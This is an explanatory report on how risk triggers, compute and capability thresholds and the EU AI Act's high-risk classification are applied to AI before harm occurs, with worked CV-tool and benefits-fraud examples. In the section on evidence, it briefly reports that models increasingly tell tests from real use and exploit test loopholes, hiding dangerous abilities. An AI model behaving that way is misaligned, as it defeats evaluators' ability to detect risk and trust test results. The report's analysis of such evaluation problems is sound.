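# Applying Risk Triggers and Capability Thresholds to AI Before Harm Occurs

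## What it means to judge a risk before any harm has occurred

Many AI rules apply only to systems above some level of danger. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, reserves its heaviest duties, apart from outright bans, for "high-risk" systems, and has separate duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Since late 2023, the companies that build the most capable models have also written policies, known as frontier safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Under both the law and the company policies, a duty begins once somebody judges that a stated condition, called a trigger, has been met. That judgement usually has to be made before release, when there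 are no injuries, complaints or attacks to count.

Suppose a company has built a tool that ranks CVs. The AI Act lists recruitment tools as high-risk because, according to the European Commission's *Employment* page, hiring systems may perpetuate historical patterns of discrimination. Article 6 lets a provider take a listed tool out of the high-risk class if it poses no "significant risk" of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. The company has to decide whether its tool qualifies before it has any customers, when the tool has not yet kept any applicant from getting a job.

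Suppose a laboratory has just finished training a language model. Its framework calls for stronger safeguards if the model would give someone with no relevant training meaningful help towards building a biological weapon. Nobody has built such a weapon with the model, and the laboratory can hardly release it to find out whether someone will. Several developers in this position released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because, as Bengio and colleagues report, testing before release could not rule out such help.

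The company is somewhat better placed to judge risk than the laboratory. Employers have long hired people, there is plenty of evidence on how they discriminate, and a pilot with a few hundred applications would provide some more. The laboratory is dealing with an event that would be rare if it happened at all and might kill thousands. But each must make the first yes-or-no judgement about its own product, which has no history. For the CV tool, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explicitly make the provider responsible for the assessment, under the supervision of national market surveillance authorities.

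### Risk, triggers and thresholds

The AI Act defines risk as the combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be (European Commission, *Article 3*). EU product-safety law defines it in almost the same way, as the glossary entry *Risk* from ERA, the EU's railway agency, shows. Developers of new AI systems mostly cannot estimate probability and severity from accident records the way a toaster manufacturer can.

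Article 3(2) of the Act also does not specify how to calculate the "combination" of probability and severity. A common method is to multiply them, which gives expected harm. A 1-in-100 chance of 100 deaths and a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths are then equal, at one expected death each. An assessor could still think the second far worse without misreading the Act. For fundamental rights, severity has no obvious unit. The research project *Operationalizing 'Risk' as a Legal and Computational Concept* describes this as a puzzle in the Act, because the term "risk" implies quantities while risks to fundamental rights bring in a qualitative view.

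"Significant risk" is a qualitative trigger, meaning that applying it takes judgement rather than measurement. Article 3 of the EU AI Act contains 68 definitions, but none for this phrase. The European Parliament's negotiating text, reproduced by Digital Policy Alert, defined it as a risk that is significant "as a result of the combination of its severity ...", together with its ability to affect people. This is a useful checklist, but it is circular and gives the factors no weights, so two careful assessors could still disagree about whether a risk is significant.

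Other triggers use a threshold, a level fixed beforehand. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) sorts the main kinds by what they limit. (The Forum is an association of large developers, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.)

- A compute threshold limits the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, a general-purpose model counts as presumptively among the most capable once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the elementary sums a computer does on real numbers.
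- A capability threshold describes something a model can do which, without safeguards, would create unacceptable risk. The Forum's example is a system that gives clear instructions for synthesising a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen.
- A risk threshold limits harm itself, as a probability and a severity. Aviation has them, in the form of a maximum probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

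The severity part of an AI risk threshold is easy to specify. Britain's National Risk Register, for instance, classes an event with more than 1,000 deaths as catastrophic. The probability part is hard to estimate because AI has neither aviation's failure data nor its well-understood ways of failing. Compute is simple to measure but only loosely connected with harm. The Frontier Model Forum regards capability thresholds as an effective compromise, and they are the most common kind in company frameworks. The Forum represents firms that would be subject to any alternative, so its preference deserves somewhat less weight, but the problems with measuring risk and relying on compute don't depend on its view. Most capability thresholds are still qualitative triggers, so someone has to judge, for example, when instructions are "clear".

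### The chain from wording to correction

Any trigger depends on five things: wording, evidence, an inference from the evidence to the risk, a decision rule, and a way to make corrections later. People exercise judgement in each, including those that look mechanical.

The wording of a threshold determines whose harm counts, how much of it, and compared with what. "Meaningful help", for example, might mean help beyond what a search engine gives, or beyond what rival models already give. The risk a model adds to what is already possible is its marginal risk, and the choice of baseline can decide whether the model crosses the threshold. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) warns of "risk creep", in which each new model adds a little risk to the one before, so no single model crosses the threshold but the total keeps rising. A baseline frozen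 in, say, 2023 avoids this, but it can put a careful developer at a disadvantage against careless ones.

The next step is to gather evidence, which requires judging what to collect and how hard to look. Much of the company's evidence is in documents, because classification under the AI Act depends largely on a system's intended purpose, which the regulator reads from the instructions for use, the sales material and the technical documentation. The European Commission adds that excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service does not help a provider whose marketing promotes them. The laboratory's evidence is test results, such as scores on biology questions and perhaps a trial in which volunteers attempt a task with and without the model. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often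 distinguish test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in tests, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release.

The next step is to estimate the risk from the evidence. If the CV tool places women slightly lower in a trial, the amount of harm depends on whether recruiters read past the first page of the ranking. If the model answers virology questions well, a novice might still fail in the lab. Nuclear engineers base this estimate partly on the historical failure rates of components. Estimates for frontier AI are more often qualitative, the Frontier Model Forum notes, and numerical ones often rest on expert consultation rather than past data. This is probably the weakest of the five steps, and it is also the one where a confident number is hardest to check.

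The decision rule sets what to do at a given level of risk or of doubt. Two laboratories could both put the chance that their model gives meaningful help at 10 per cent and still respond differently. One acts unless it can rule the danger out, so it adds safeguards. The other acts only when the danger is more likely than not, so it adds none. An outsider who sees only the two decisions could easily take this for a scientific dispute, even though the laboratories agree on every fact.

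A judgement about risk can be corrected later. The AI Act provides for a yearly review of its list of high-risk uses, and the European Commission can add uses, remove them, or change the conditions of the exemption. Providers of high-risk systems must also collect experience from systems in use, and the Act's definition of a "serious incident" covers breaches of the law protecting fundamental rights as well as deaths and injuries. So if a CV tool discriminates, evidence of it should emerge in time, though a rejected applicant rarely learns why, and the pattern appears only across many applicants. Companies also revise their frameworks, as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did in their second-generation versions. But they can learn only a limited amount from experience. If a laboratory adds safeguards and no attack follows, it can't tell whether the safeguards worked or the model was never dangerous.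 If it adds none and an attack does follow, it can correct its judgement only after people have been killed.

### Rules and standards

The legal distinction between rules and standards helps with the wording. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) separates the two by timing. A rule has its content before anyone acts, while a standard gets its content when someone applies it to what a person has done. "Do not exceed 90 kilometres an hour" is a rule, and "drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard. Rules take more work to write because somebody must decide the right content in advance. Standards take more work to use because everyone who wants to comply, and every court, must work out the content again.

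The compute limit is a rule, and its great advantage is predictability. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a word or piece of a word in the training text). Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 operations, which is under the European limit. Training it on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^25, which is over the limit. The developer can work this out before buying any computer time, and a regulator with the same two numbers will get the same answer.

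A fixed compute threshold doesn't closely match risk, because models don't suddenly become more dangerous at 10^25 floating-point operations. Better training methods let developers build risky systems with less compute than people used to think necessary, so a fixed threshold can miss small models with harmful abilities. According to the Frontier Model Forum, it can also overwhelm evaluators with large, harmless models. The Forum concludes that compute is at best a first filter.

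"Significant risk" is a standard, so the assessor may consider anything relevant, such as who uses the tool, what they do with its output, and whether a rejected applicant can complain. This means it can in principle fit every case, but it gives the company little to plan with. The timing Kaplow describes is a problem here, because the provider has to apply the standard now and the authoritative reading comes later, from the Court of Justice of the EU. That reading may be a long way off, since amendments of July 2026 moved the duties for recruitment tools to 2 December 2027, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains. Until a court rules, the provider decides what the phrase means, and it would usually prefer to find that its tool poses no significant risk.

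Officials can narrow a standard with examples, as the European Commission has done in guidelines that are still a draft and will not be binding. In one example, an employment agency uses a system to rank candidates for vacancies. Caseworkers use the results, but the Commission denies the system the exemption because the ranking directly affects which candidates the agency refers to employers. This example is close to a rule for companies with very similar tools, but companies with rather different tools would have to argue by analogy.

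Kaplow's analysis also implies that a rule is better when the same kind of conduct comes up very often, because the answer can be worked out once and written down, while a standard is better when cases are few and unlike each other. CV tools are numerous and much alike, and frontier models appear a few at a time and differ in ways that matter, so one might expect a rule for the tools and a standard for the models. The two triggers used as examples here instead apply a standard to the tools and a rule to the models. The contrast is less stark in the full Act, where "significant risk" qualifies a fairly rule-like list of uses and the compute figure only sets up a presumption.

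### Two errors, and two ways of being reliable

A trigger can produce a false alarm about a harmless system or miss a dangerous one. Bengio and colleagues describe policymakers as facing the same two errors on a larger scale, and call this an "evidence dilemma." Acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

Both errors concern the risk at the time of the judgement, not what happened next. If a model really carried a 1-in-20 chance of contributing to a disaster, raising the alarm was correct, even though no disaster would follow 19 times in 20. A single quiet year is therefore very little evidence of whether an assessor was right. With enough similar cases, one could compare the stated chances with the outcomes. That may be feasible some day for CV tools, but everyone hopes there will never be enough cases to do it for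 biological weapons.

Assessors can be consistent without being accurate. They are consistent when they give the same answer on the same facts, and accurate when that answer is right. Suppose three of ten models are dangerous, though in practice nobody would know this. Six of the ten exceed a compute limit, including two of the dangerous ones. The third dangerous model is small, but its developer trained it heavily on biological data. Any two assessors who read the compute records correctly will agree on all ten models, but they will raise four false alarms and miss one dangerous model, so the rule is right about five of the ten.

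Suppose two biologists judge the same ten models from their test results. Each gets eight right, but they make mistakes on different models, so they agree on only six. They are less consistent than the compute limit but much more accurate. A public worried about pathogens would prefer the biologists, though a company that wants to know how its models will be classified would still have reason to prefer the limit.

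Disagreement between two assessors sets a minimum for their average error rate. When they differ on a yes-or-no question with a right answer, one of them is wrong, so they can disagree on no more cases than the sum of their errors. If they disagree on 40 per cent of cases, their average error rate is at least 20 per cent (which is what the two biologists have). Anyone can measure disagreement before harm occurs by giving the same file to two teams who do not confer. A high rate of disagreement shows that something is wrong, but a low rate does not rule out both teams making the same mistake. The calculation also assumes that a right answer exists. Two assessors judging whether there is a "significant risk" to fundamental rights may agree on every probability and differ only on how much unfairness to an applicant is too much. Until a court decides what the phrase means, that question has no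 settled answer, so their disagreement does not show that either is wrong.

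## How the EU AI Act decides that a system poses a significant risk

EU legislators judged in advance how likely and how severe the harm from whole categories of AI use would be, and wrote the results into Article 6 and two annexes of the AI Act. To find out whether a CV-screening tool is high-risk, its provider therefore mostly compares the tool's purpose with what the annexes list, rather than estimating the harm to applicants itself. It must do this before the tool goes on sale.

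Article 6(1) covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. Article 6(2) covers systems for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment. Providers of Annex III systems can claim an exemption under Article 6(3) if the system does not pose a "significant risk" of harm. Manufacturers of regulated products have no such exemption.

The fullest official account of these steps is the draft guidelines that the European Commission published on 19 May 2026, after missing its 2 February deadline. Renate Nikolay, a senior official, indicated in January that the guidance needed more time because it had to provide legal certainty, according to the National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification*. The consultation ran until 23 July, and the Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026, according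 to *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, a guide from the compliance vendor Secure Privacy. No final version appears to have come out by early October. The draft is not binding, but Secure Privacy expects national authorities to start from it, so a provider that departs from it will need to document good reasons.

### AI in regulated products

Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. It must be a product covered by one of the EU safety laws in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product. The product must also need an outside check, known as a third-party conformity assessment, before sale. Legislators had already decided in older law which products were dangerous enough to need this check, and the AI Act extends that decision to the safety-relevant AI inside them.

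It is hard to decide what counts as a safety component. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, tightened the definition because the old one risked classifying too many systems as high-risk. A component now counts if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. New paragraphs in Article 6 exclude AI that serves only convenience, efficiency, performance optimisation or similar purposes, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

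Under the Commission's May draft, software that optimises combustion in a household gas appliance is a safety component even if the provider describes its purpose as efficiency, because a failure could produce carbon monoxide or cause an explosion or a fire, according to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems*. The draft predates the July wording, but the classification is probably the same, since the new text also depends on what a failure would do, regardless of how often the software fails.

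The July regulation narrowed the product route in two other ways. A product does not count if it needs an outside check only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as possible radio interference. Machinery is now largely outside the AI Act. The Commission must instead add matching AI requirements to the law on machinery, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

### The list of uses in Annex III

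Annex III lists eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential private and public services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Only certain uses within each area are high-risk. Employment, for example, has two entries, one for recruiting and selecting people and one for managing existing workers, which includes promotion, dismissal and monitoring. The European Commission treats the list as exhaustive, so a system for any other use is not high-risk under Article 6(2), regardless of how much harm it might do.

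Whether a system is on the list depends only on its intended purpose, which the provider sets through what it writes about the product. To make this rule harder to get round, the European Commission reads all the provider's materials together. Suppose a company sells a document assistant "for every business task" and never mentions recruitment. If the assistant could feasibly and foreseeably screen job applications, the Commission would treat screening as part of its intended purpose. The company can avoid this by clearly and consistently excluding recruitment in everything it publishes. An employer that then used the assistant for screening anyway could itself take on the provider's duties.

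Human involvement does not take a system off the high-risk list. According to the European Commission, it cannot change what a system is for, so a hiring system stays on the list even if a recruiter makes every final decision. The Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so it would be odd if promising that oversight removed a system from the high-risk class. Human involvement matters only as evidence that the system's own task is minor, which bears on whether the exemption applies.

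A provider also cannot obtain the exemption by splitting a system into components. When several components work together towards a listed use and their joint output materially influences a decision about someone, the Commission assesses them as one system, and a component that would qualify for the exemption by itself loses it. The same applies to AI agents that pass work to each other. A component stays eligible only if it is "genuinely separable" and its outputs don't influence the individual case.

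### The exemption for minor tasks

Article 6(3) exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk. The provider needs to meet only one of four conditions to qualify for the exemption, and the European Commission gives examples of each.

- The system performs a narrow procedural task. Software that sorts school applications by the grade applied for qualifies. Software that labels documents "useful" or "less useful" does not, because it makes a value judgement.
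- The system improves the result of work that a person has already finished. It may flag contradictions in a completed decision, but it may not propose a substantially different one.
- The system detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them. The Act's own example is a check for anomalies in a teacher's marking. A person may change the original decision afterwards, but only after a proper review.
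- The system prepares for an assessment. It may show a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions, but it may not recommend what to do about a particular claimant.

All four conditions describe tasks, and none refers to the probability or severity of harm. Under the Commission's draft, a provider whose system meets one of them does not also have to show that the system poses no significant risk, as there is "no separate or independent assessment" of risk. The system may therefore count as posing no significant risk even though some risks remain.

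The same reading also works against providers. Suppose a company tests its ranking tool on 10,000 old applications and finds no difference in how the tool treats men and women. This result would not exempt the tool, because ranking candidates meets none of the four conditions. The company would still have to comply with the rules for high-risk systems, though the test would presumably help it do so.

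In the draft, however, the European Commission wants the conditions for exemption interpreted narrowly, because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. It also reads them in light of the opening words of Article 6(3), under which an exempt system should not materially influence the outcome of a decision. In the part on recruitment, it goes further and calls it "key" to examine a tool's potential impact on candidates' careers, or the risk of discrimination. A provider deciding whether its tool is "preparatory" therefore has to consider the tool's effects.

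A provider relying on one of the conditions need not estimate probability or severity, but it can't rely on the label of the task alone. It still has to judge how much the output influences the decision, and competent people can disagree about that. The draft gives the example of a tool that checks applicants' professional accreditations against official registers and returns "confirmed" or "not confirmed". The Commission exempts it as a narrow procedural task because its function is limited and it does not shape the selection of candidates beyond confirming a fact. But a lawyer whose bar membership comes back as "not confirmed" might reasonably think that the tool had influenced the outcome.

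The Court of Justice could also disagree with the Commission. It might hold, for instance, that "significant risk" is a separate test, so that a plainly dangerous system stays in the high-risk class even if its task is narrow.

### Profiling

A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets any of the four conditions. The Act takes its definition of profiling from EU data protection law, which defines it as automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their performance at work, health, reliability or behaviour. Every AI system involves automated processing, so the provider only has to check whether its system uses personal data to evaluate a person.

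Sorting people by age, sex or height is not necessarily profiling if nobody draws conclusions from it. Customs software that rates a shipment's risk from its route and container number is not profiling either, because it evaluates goods. The people profiled can be different from those the list is meant to protect. In an example from the European Commission, software that looks for inconsistencies in a firm's hiring decisions could meet the condition on past patterns. If the software also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, it is profiling them, and the provider loses the exemption.

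### A CV tool in three versions

Suppose the company's first version extracts names, degrees and dates from CVs and puts them into a database that recruiters can search. Article 6(1) does not apply, because recruitment software is not a safety component of a regulated product. Annex III does apply, because the tool analyses job applications, so the company turns to the exemption. A European Commission draft exempts an almost identical tool, but its reasoning is slightly muddled: it calls the task "narrow procedural" but cites the provision on preparatory tasks. The company's tool would probably meet either condition. It does not profile anyone, because it copies information from CVs without evaluating the applicants.

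The tool could lose the exemption if the database listed search results by "best match" instead of by date, because it would then be ranking people. In a similar example about visa files, the Commission allows the exemption only if the software does not rank documents in a way that evaluates them, hide any of them, or suggest what to do next.

Version two scores each applicant and shows recruiters the highest scores first. The company has to check the exemption again, and the tool now meets none of the conditions. Scoring applicants is not a narrow procedural task, and evaluating a particular candidate goes beyond preparation. The tool also isn't improving an assessment that a recruiter has already finished, or detecting patterns in past decisions, because it evaluates new applicants. Version two is therefore high-risk. The draft's example of such a tool is high-risk even though recruiters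 can override the ranking, because the ranking is a primary input to their decision.

The company might try to keep the exemption for its extraction software by selling it as a separate module. If the module feeds the ranking, the Commission assesses the two together and both are high-risk. The case would be harder if the company sold only the extraction module and an employer connected it to another firm's ranking software. The module's output would then influence decisions, possibly without the company's knowledge, and the draft is unclear on whether the module would still count as separable.

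Version three searches social media and financial records, where the law allows it, and rates each applicant's reliability. The draft includes such a background-checking tool and classes it as high-risk because it profiles applicants. But version two may already be profiling. It automatically processes personal data to predict how well someone would do a job, which fits the definition. The Commission decides most of its ranking examples on the tool's influence and doesn't mention profiling. The classification is the same either way, but the reason for it matters if a provider argues that recruiters barely look at the tool's scores, because that argument might weaken the case based on influence but wouldn't help against a finding of profiling.

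Being high-risk does not make any of these versions illegal. The company may sell versions two and three if it meets the Act's requirements, and some customers may also have to assess the effect on fundamental rights before using them.

### The definition that Parliament proposed

The definition in Parliament's 2023 negotiating text would have required a provider to weigh the severity, intensity, probability and duration of the risk and its ability to affect people. The final Act dropped that definition and relies mainly on the four conditions to determine whether a risk is significant.

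Suppose version one often fails to recognise foreign degrees and leaves the field blank. Recruiters who search for people with a master's degree never see those applicants. If the tool handles 50,000 applications a year and makes this mistake with 4 per cent of them, it affects 2,000 people. Under Parliament's factors, the high probability and the number of people would both count towards a significant risk. Under the Commission's draft, the tool is likely to remain exempt because of the kind of task it performs, although an authority might argue that it influences outcomes.

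The reverse can happen with version two. Under Parliament's factors, a provider with few customers and excellent test results could have argued that harm was unlikely and would affect very few people. The final Act doesn't allow for that argument. Assessors will usually find it easier to agree on whether a tool ranks people than on whether a risk is intense or long-lasting, so the final text probably makes classification more consistent. Whether it also makes classification more accurate depends on how well the type of task predicts harm, and the foreign degrees example suggests that the type of task will sometimes be a poor predictor.

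### Records and registration

A provider assesses for itself whether its system is exempt, and nobody has to approve the exemption before the product goes on sale. Article 6(4) requires the provider to document the assessment. According to the European Commission, the document should describe the system's intended purpose and explain why the system is on the Annex III list, which exemption condition it meets, and why it does not profile anyone. A market surveillance authority can request the document at any time, reclassify the system, and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

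Under Article 49(2), the provider must also register the exempt system in a public EU database. The European Union kept this duty in the July 2026 regulation, calling registration "crucial" for market surveillance and public accountability. Providers no longer have to include a short summary of the grounds for the exemption or list the member states where the system is available, as the 2024 text required, but they must still name the condition they rely on.

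The cut saves providers very little work, since they must still write out their reasons for the file, but it makes more difference to outsiders. A researcher or a rejected applicant will be able to see that a company claims its tool is "preparatory", but not why, and only the authorities can demand the full assessment. This makes it harder for anyone else to find out whether providers with similar tools have reasoned in the same way.

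### How the list changes

The Commission weighs probability and severity when it changes Annex III, the list of high-risk uses. Article 7 allows it to add a use if the risk is at least as great as that of the uses already on the list. The Commission must consider, among other things, whether such systems have already caused harm or raised documented concerns, how intense the harm could be, and how many people it could affect. It must also consider whether people can avoid the system, whether they are in a weak position relative to whoever uses it, whether a bad outcome can be reversed, and what benefits the system brings.

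These criteria resemble the factors in Parliament's definition, but a public body applies them to a whole category of systems, using whatever evidence has built up. This is more promising than asking each company to apply them to its own product. Because the Commission compares the category with existing entries in Annex III, it also doesn't have to define how much risk is significant in absolute terms. But Article 7 doesn't weight the criteria or specify which entry to use for the comparison. Annex III includes both police polygraphs and targeted job advertisements, so the choice of entry could decide the result.

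Taking a use off the list is harder, because the Commission must find that the use no longer poses a significant risk and that removing it would not lower the overall level of protection. Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can block any change to the list within three months.

Article 112 requires the Commission to review the list in Annex III every year, but the Commission can add uses only within the eight existing areas. Adding a ninth would require new legislation, and the Commission has to report on whether a new area is needed only every four years, starting in 2028. The July 2026 regulation changed the dates, the paperwork and the product route but left every entry in the list unchanged.

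### When the duties begin

The rules for Annex III systems apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The European Union said it delayed them because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities.

A system already on the market on the relevant date is exempt from the high-risk rules until its provider significantly changes the design. A provider that has lawfully sold a single unit by then can keep selling the same model. A company that launches version two of the CV tool in November 2027 could therefore sell it unchanged for years without meeting the requirements, while a competitor that launches an equally risky tool in January 2028 would have to meet them at once. If the first company had launched only version one and added the ranking later,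 the addition would probably count as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

### Dangerous uses off the list and harmless uses on it

A list, like any trigger, can miss dangerous systems, because nobody has listed their use, or flag harmless ones, because their use is on the list. The European Commission's own examples show how this can happen.

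An employment agency's software that recommends vacancies to jobseekers is high-risk, but similar software that a jobseeker signs up for privately is not, because the jobseeker controls it and the employer has no part in it. If both showed women worse-paid jobs, the women would lose out in much the same way. Software that scores a sole trader's creditworthiness also falls outside the high-risk list if it uses only business data, though a bad score could still ruin the trader.

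The Act is also likely to class some systems as high-risk when they do not pose a significant risk. One system the Commission classes as high-risk measures the eyesight and reaction speed of would-be pilots and compares the results with fixed thresholds. It might well be fairer and more reliable than a human examiner, but it does not qualify for the exemption because its results decide who is eligible.

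The main argument for a list is legal certainty. A company can usually find out whether its product counts as high-risk before paying to develop it, and the European Commission notes that the classification has the same effect in every member state. Wrongly classifying a harmless system as high-risk also does limited damage, because the provider has to do extra work but can keep the system on the market. The exemption excludes some harmless systems, and the annual review provides a way to add dangerous ones.

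This is a good defence of the list in ordinary cases. A company that uses a tool to rank job applicants can tell without a lawyer that the tool is on the list. Marginal cases are much less certain, and the Commission has needed more than 140 pages to explain Annex III and its exemption. Much of that explanation covers phrases such as "materially influence", which still require judgement.

The defence is also stronger for false alarms than for missed risks. A provider with a listed use has to show that an exemption applies, much as the precautionary principle would suggest. An unlisted use stays out of the high-risk class until the Commission can show that its risk matches that of the uses already listed. By then, the evidence may include harm the system has already done to people. Other laws, including those on discrimination and data protection, still protect people in the meantime, but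 the AI Act's high-risk rules do not require the provider to look for the problem before it sells the system.

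## Estimating risk to fundamental rights case by case

Because of the AI Act's list, most providers don't have to estimate how likely their own system is to harm someone. By contrast, Article 35 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, requires an impact assessment before any use of personal data that is "likely to result in a high risk" to people's rights and freedoms. The organisation itself has to work out whether its plans fit that description.

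Suppose a city's benefits agency wants to screen its 100,000 claimants for fraud. A model will score each claimant from payment records, tax data and household details, and caseworkers will investigate those with the highest scores. The agency has never used such a model, so it has no past data on the harm the screening might do.

### When data protection law requires an assessment

Article 35 gives three examples of high-risk processing. They are extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, large-scale use of sensitive data, and large-scale monitoring of public places. Other processing can be just as risky, so the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* (2017), from what was then the EU's advisory body on data protection, set out nine criteria:

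- evaluating or scoring people, which includes predicting their behaviour
- automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects
- systematic monitoring
- sensitive or highly personal data
- processing on a large scale
- combining datasets in ways people would not expect
- data about vulnerable people, such as children, patients or employees
- new technology, or new uses of it
- processing that stops people from exercising a right or using a service or contract

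As a rule of thumb, processing that meets two of the criteria needs an assessment. Two assessors would be unlikely to disagree about whether the fraud screen needs one, since it meets at least five. It scores people, covers a large population, combines datasets, affects people who depend on the agency, and could cause them to lose a service.

The rule of thumb counts criteria without weighing them, so it works less well in closer cases. In the Working Party's examples, a company that monitors its employees' computers meets two criteria and probably needs an assessment. A doctor practising alone also meets two, sensitive data and vulnerable people, but probably does not need one. The controller (the organisation that decides why and how to process the data) may decide that meeting one criterion is enough to require an assessment, or that meeting two is not, but it must document its reasons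 in the second case. Some criteria also require judgement. Assessors decide whether processing is "large scale" from factors such as how many people it covers and how long it lasts, with no numerical threshold. They may still disagree, but disagreements about "large scale" are easier to settle than disagreements about "high risk".

Read literally, "likely to result in a high risk" requires controllers to estimate the likelihood of a likelihood, because the Working Party defines a risk as a scenario estimated in terms of severity and likelihood. The criteria in the guidelines spare controllers this problem, since they mostly have to recognise features of their own plans.

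It must also count those features without allowing for its safeguards. Safeguards are considered later, in the assessment itself, which must describe the processing, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks, and set out measures against them. If the risks are still high after those measures, the controller must consult the data protection authority. Judging the remaining risk is harder than counting features, because it depends on how well safeguards will work before anyone has tried them in this setting.

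An unnecessary assessment takes staff time, while skipping a required one can bring a fine of up to €10 million or 2 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Working Party therefore recommends doing the assessment when in doubt.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which succeeded the Working Party, has since tried to make completed assessments more alike. The EDPB's *Enhancing compliance and consistency* (2026) announced a common template in April. Mondaq's *EDPB publishes draft DPIA template for public consultation* (2026) describes it as a baseline that all EU authorities should readily accept, although the template was still a draft when the consultation closed in June. A common format makes assessments easier to compare, but one controller can still rate a risk "low" where another would rate it "high". In November 2025 the European Commission also proposed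 a single EU list of processing that requires an assessment, to replace the national lists.

### The AI Act's own impact assessment

Article 27 of the AI Act adds a fundamental rights impact assessment for some deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system. These include public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27*. The benefits agency would have to do this assessment, because Annex III includes systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits. A private employer that bought the CV-ranking tool generally would not have to. It would probably still need the data protection assessment, since the tool scores people and can lose them a contract.

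The agency must describe how and how often it will use the screen, whom it could affect, which specific harms they could suffer, how staff will oversee it, and what the agency will do if something goes wrong. Article 27 gives no scale for severity or likelihood and sets no level of risk at which the agency must abandon its plan. The agency reports the results to the market surveillance authority on a standard template, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27*. The duty starts in December 2027, along with the other rules for Annex III systems, and the Commission's AI Office is still developing that template, according to *AI Impact Assessment Template*, a guide from the vendor Aona.

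An agency can answer every question in a questionnaire and still get the answers wrong. Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, is also wary of relying on questionnaires alone. Under the original Article 27, the fundamental rights assessment "complements" the data protection assessment. A later wording, in *Article 27 fundamental rights impact assessment for high risk AI systems*, lets the deployer refer to the data protection assessment or copy parts of it. This saves work, but an agency that underestimated a likelihood in the first assessment can now carry the mistake into the second without rechecking it.

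### The Council of Europe's method

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, has published a fuller method called HUDERIA. It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and public bodies and companies can choose whether to use it. It grew out of a proposal by the Alan Turing Institute, *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework* (2022), which took teams through 20 prompts grouped by principle. Under human dignity, for instance, a team would consider whether a system might humiliate people or deceive them by seeming human.

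The Council of Europe's *Methodology for the Risk and Impact Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024) has four parts. A team of technical and non-technical people first studies the system and its setting and roughly estimates the risks. It then consults the people the system could affect, assesses the risks in detail, and plans how to reduce them. The team can stop after the first part if harm looks unlikely or insignificant. This early sorting is meant to find systems that pose "significant risk", the same phrase as in the AI Act, but again the methodology does not define how much risk is significant.

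For each possible harm and each affected group, the team considers four variables:

- scale, meaning how serious the harm is for those who suffer it
- scope, meaning how many people it affects and for how long
- reversibility, meaning how far they can get back to where they were, and with how much effort
- probability

The first three make up severity. If the fraud screen wrongly stops someone's payments, the scale is large for a household without savings. The agency can repay the money within weeks, but it can't undo an eviction as easily. Reversibility also varies between groups, since a claimant who struggles with official letters will need more effort to get the money back.

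HUDERIA does not define levels for these variables or prescribe a way to combine them. The authorities or the project team may choose a calculation, a matrix or rules in words. Two competent teams could therefore follow the method and give the same screen different risk levels. The Council of Europe kept this freedom in its 2026 edition. The *HUDERIA Model* (2026) reports that the Council's Committee of Ministers approved supporting materials for the first part in February, while the materials on consultation were still to come.

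If the team finds the system incompatible with human rights, the agency should not use it. Otherwise, HUDERIA ranks avoiding a harm above reducing it, and both above restoring or compensating people afterwards. The agency could avoid most of the harm by continuing every payment until a caseworker has confirmed fraud.

### How many people the fraud screen would harm

Suppose half of the 100,000 claimants were born in the country and half were born abroad. The screen's false-positive rate, the share of honest claimants it flags, is 4 per cent for the first group and 8 per cent for the second. If everyone were honest, the screen would wrongly flag 2,000 people in the first group and 4,000 in the second, or 6,000 in all.

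Some claimants commit fraud, so the real figure is slightly lower. If 2 per cent of each group do, 49,000 people in each are honest, and the screen wrongly flags 1,960 in one group and 3,920 in the other, or 5,880 in total. If it also catches 70 per cent of the 2,000 people committing fraud, it correctly flags 1,400. About four in five of the people it flags (5,880 out of 7,280) have done nothing wrong.

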